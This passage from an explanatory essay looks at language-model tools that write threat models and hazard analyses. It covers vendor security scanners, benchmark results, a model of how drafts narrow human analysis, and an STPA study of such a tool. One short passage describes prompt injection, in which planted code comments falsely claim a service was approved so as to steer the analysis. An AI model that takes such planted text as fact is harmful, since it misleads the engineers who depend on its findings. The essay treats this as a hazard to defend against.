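Current models would probably do better. But these figures mostly measure the quality of what a model wrote, and give little information about the hazards it missed.

The length of an analysis depends heavily on which model writes it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* ran its tool with five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The paper doesn't establish how many of these were real problems, so the longer lists may be more thorough or just more repetitive.

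### Security products that write threat models

Two of the largest AI companies now sell this kind of analysis as part of a code scanner. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* describes a product, in beta, that reads up to eight repositories, writes a threat model, searches for vulnerabilities and scans again as the code changes. OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes a similar product, in research preview, that also tries to reproduce each vulnerability in an isolated environment, then proposes a fix for people to review.

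The threat models in these products can be very short. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* gives a four-sentence example that states what a service accepts, which other services it relies on and where the scan should concentrate. This mostly answers "What are we working on?", and the scan then looks for what can go wrong. A company could have a current threat model for every repository without any employee having read one.

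Both companies tell customers to correct the draft. Anthropic warns that a threat model written from code can miss how the customer deploys the software and which risks the customer has accepted.

OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that during testing, false positives fell by more than 50 percent and cases of overstated severity fell by more than 90 percent. These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no starting rates. VentureBeat reports that Checkmarx, a competitor, checked eight vulnerabilities reported by an early version of Anthropic's scanner and found that only two were real.

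Two tests from October 2026 are more informative. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 265 real code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. A tool got credit only if it explained the cause of the vulnerability. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications. Tal, Liu and colleagues work for Snyk, whose conventional scanner was one of the tools tested.

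| Test | Tool | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| 265 code changes | GPT-5.6 Sol in a general coding tool | 148 (56%) |
| 265 code changes | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex Security | 126 (48%) |
| 108 vulnerabilities | Snyk Code | 89 (82%) |
| 108 vulnerabilities | Claude Code's security review with Opus 5 | 85 (79%) |
| 108 vulnerabilities | Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 (31%) |

On real code changes, the specialized product found fewer vulnerabilities than the same model in an ordinary coding tool, at about five times the cost. Most of the shortfall came from cases where it reported nothing. It may also raise fewer false alarms, but Yang and colleagues did not measure those. They also ran the product without the step that tries to reproduce each vulnerability. By contrast, a security program from Anthropic raised Opus 5.5's result by 7.7 percentage points, at about ten times the cost.

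The 31 percent in the last row partly reflects strict scoring. Codex Security identified the right file for 80 of the 108 vulnerabilities but usually pointed to a line above the dangerous one. A developer could probably find the flaw from there. A wrong explanation is a bigger problem, because a developer who trusts it may fix the wrong thing. On real code changes, in 68 percent of the misses by models in general coding tools, the model flagged a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem.

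Neither test scored the threat models, so the results don't show whether writing one helped. The tools were fast, though. The AI tools that Tal and colleagues compared directly with Snyk's scanner took 2.4 to 8.9 hours for all 20 applications, or roughly 7 to 27 minutes each.

### Whether a draft narrows the search

Siddique argues that a model's draft can make a hazard analysis worse by limiting what the human analyst considers. The analyst adopts the draft's categories, spends most of the time checking its entries, and doubts any hazard she finds that the draft doesn't include. Her manager also gives her less time because a draft already exists. Siddique calls the combined effect the competence shadow.

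Let *a* be the share of hazards the model finds, *h* the share a person would find alone, and *k* the fraction of that ability she keeps after reading the model's draft. Together they find *a* + (1 − *a*)*kh* of the hazards. In Siddique's example, the model finds 65 percent and the person would find 85 percent alone. The four effects multiply her ability by 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, so *k* is about 0.10. Together they find 68 percent, fewer than she would have found alone. If she works first and then asks the model what she missed, they find 90 percent.

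Siddique says these values are illustrative, not measured. The comparison also gives the two arrangements different amounts of time. The 68 percent assumes that the manager has cut the analyst's time by 40 percent, and the 90 percent assumes no cut. Applying the same formulas with equal time gives a different picture:

| Who starts | Full time | 40 percent less time |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 70% | 68% |
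| The person | 90% | 67% |

Having the person start the analysis works much better than having the language model start it if the person has the full time, but the order hardly matters if they have less. On these assumptions, a company that has its analysts start but also shortens their schedule loses nearly all the benefit of having them start.

The assumption about the person's skill matters even more. In the newspaper study, students using STRIDE found about 36 percent of the applicable threats. If the person starts there instead of at 85 percent, a draft from the model raises the share found to 66 percent, even with all four effects at full strength. A team that would otherwise skip the analysis gains still more. The objection therefore applies mainly to organizations with good analysts, and most teams that skip threat modeling don't have any.

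Whether letting the model start does harm also depends on how many of the hazards it finds. Siddique puts the minimum for avoiding harm at 74 percent, but the paper's own formula gives about 84 percent. ThreMoLIA's 93 percent on applications full of known flaws would pass either threshold. The low scores on expert-level threats suggest that a tool could fall well short on an unfamiliar system.

Some evidence suggests that drafts narrow people's thinking. Siddique cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities. The Dutch security staff saw teams copy a worked example exactly. Neither case measures the effect on hazard analysis. Multiplying the four effects may also count the same loss more than once, because an analyst who adopts the draft's categories will also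 explore less.

Drafts can also broaden what people consider, a possibility that Siddique's formula for a model-first analysis rules out. One of the market-report developers read about prompt injection in someone else's analysis and was surprised by it.

A reviewer can't tell from a finished FMEA table whether a person searched for hazards or only edited a model's list. Siddique therefore suggests that safety assessors ask how people and the model divided the work. A company could add this question to its release gate with little effort.

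### A hazard analysis of the analysis tool

A tool that writes hazard analyses can itself contribute to an accident, for example by leaving out a hazard that engineers then don't control. The researchers behind *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to this kind of tool in July 2026. The controllers included the language model, the software that checks its output, and the engineer. The hazards they found included these:

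- The tool doesn't record a request to the model.
- The tool's instructions change between two runs.
- Two models appear to disagree completely because they use different names for the same things.
- The tool emails a report that still contains errors.
- Somebody tampers with the system description to steer the analysis.

The last hazard is prompt injection again. If a tool reads the shop's repository, an attacker who can add comments to the code might write that a security team has already approved the refund service.

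The researchers derived eight constraints from the hazards, such as logging every request, fixing the model version, and treating the system description as untrusted. Ordinary code enforces them. For instance, the tool won't email a report with unresolved errors unless the engineer writes down a reason.

When the tool then analyzed itself, the results mentioned all eight constraints with two strong models, but only three with two weaker ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models' instructions already contained the eight constraints and the scoring looked for keywords. Without those instructions, the weaker models mentioned an average of 4.7 of the eight over three runs, which is more convincing.

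A separate set of 21 rules covers how the model should write. For example, it must not invent safety standards. On 20 requests designed to provoke bad behavior, these rules raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. Adding the eight constraints made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because they mostly concern logs and exports.

The hazards listed above concern the tool's records and reports. Another hazard is that an engineer stops looking for more hazards because the draft seems complete, which is harder to prevent with code. Two of the 21 rules are meant to address this by having the model ask for review and encourage people to challenge its findings.

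A short list of hazards from a tool is no better evidence of safety than a threat modeling session that finds few threats. The shop could test its tool on a copy of the refund assistant with known mistakes, such as the 30-day return period. If the tool misses most of them, a short list for the real system is very weak evidence that the system is safe.

### What people still have to decide

The return period also shows why somebody has to choose what the tool reads. The instructions in the shop's repository set a 30-day return period, and the assistant follows them. Nothing in the repository shows that the shop promised 60 days, or that nobody reads the complaints. Anthropic's product accepts extra documents, so the developers could add the published return policy, but they would first have to realize that it matters.

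The vendor makes some of these choices too. Claude Code's security review excludes or restricts three classes of vulnerability. Tal and colleagues found that the review caught 9 of the 20 vulnerabilities in those classes, while the same model with more general instructions caught 16.

Judging severity is also hard to delegate to a language model. Anthropic's product rates a finding by how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage would follow, and reserves the top rating for attacks that need no login. This scale is sensible for break-ins, but the wrong return period involves no attacker, so the scale gives no guidance on how serious it is to refuse thousands of valid claims.

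Finding more problems also makes follow-up harder. In 30 days, OpenAI's scanner reported 11,353 critical or high-severity findings in code from its early customers. traeai's *使用大语言模型保障源代码安全*, a repost of an Anthropic guide, states that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in open-source software by May 22, 2026, and knew of fixes for 97 of them, or 6 percent. Some of the reports may have been recent, and many open-source projects depend on volunteers, but the guide says the bottleneck is now checking, prioritizing and fixing vulnerabilities.

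The products help with part of this. In Anthropic's, a team can make a named person responsible for a finding, or record the finding as an accepted risk if it decides not to fix it. That is better than a report that each team expects another to deal with, but the named person still needs time to do the work.

A team may also learn less when a model does the analysis. None of these evaluations measured whether reading a generated report teaches developers to think about attacks, as the Dutch security staff believed their sessions did. The shop's developers could spend half an hour looking for one threat per STRIDE letter before they open the tool's report. Comparing their list with the report would then show them which threats they tend to overlook and which the tool misses.
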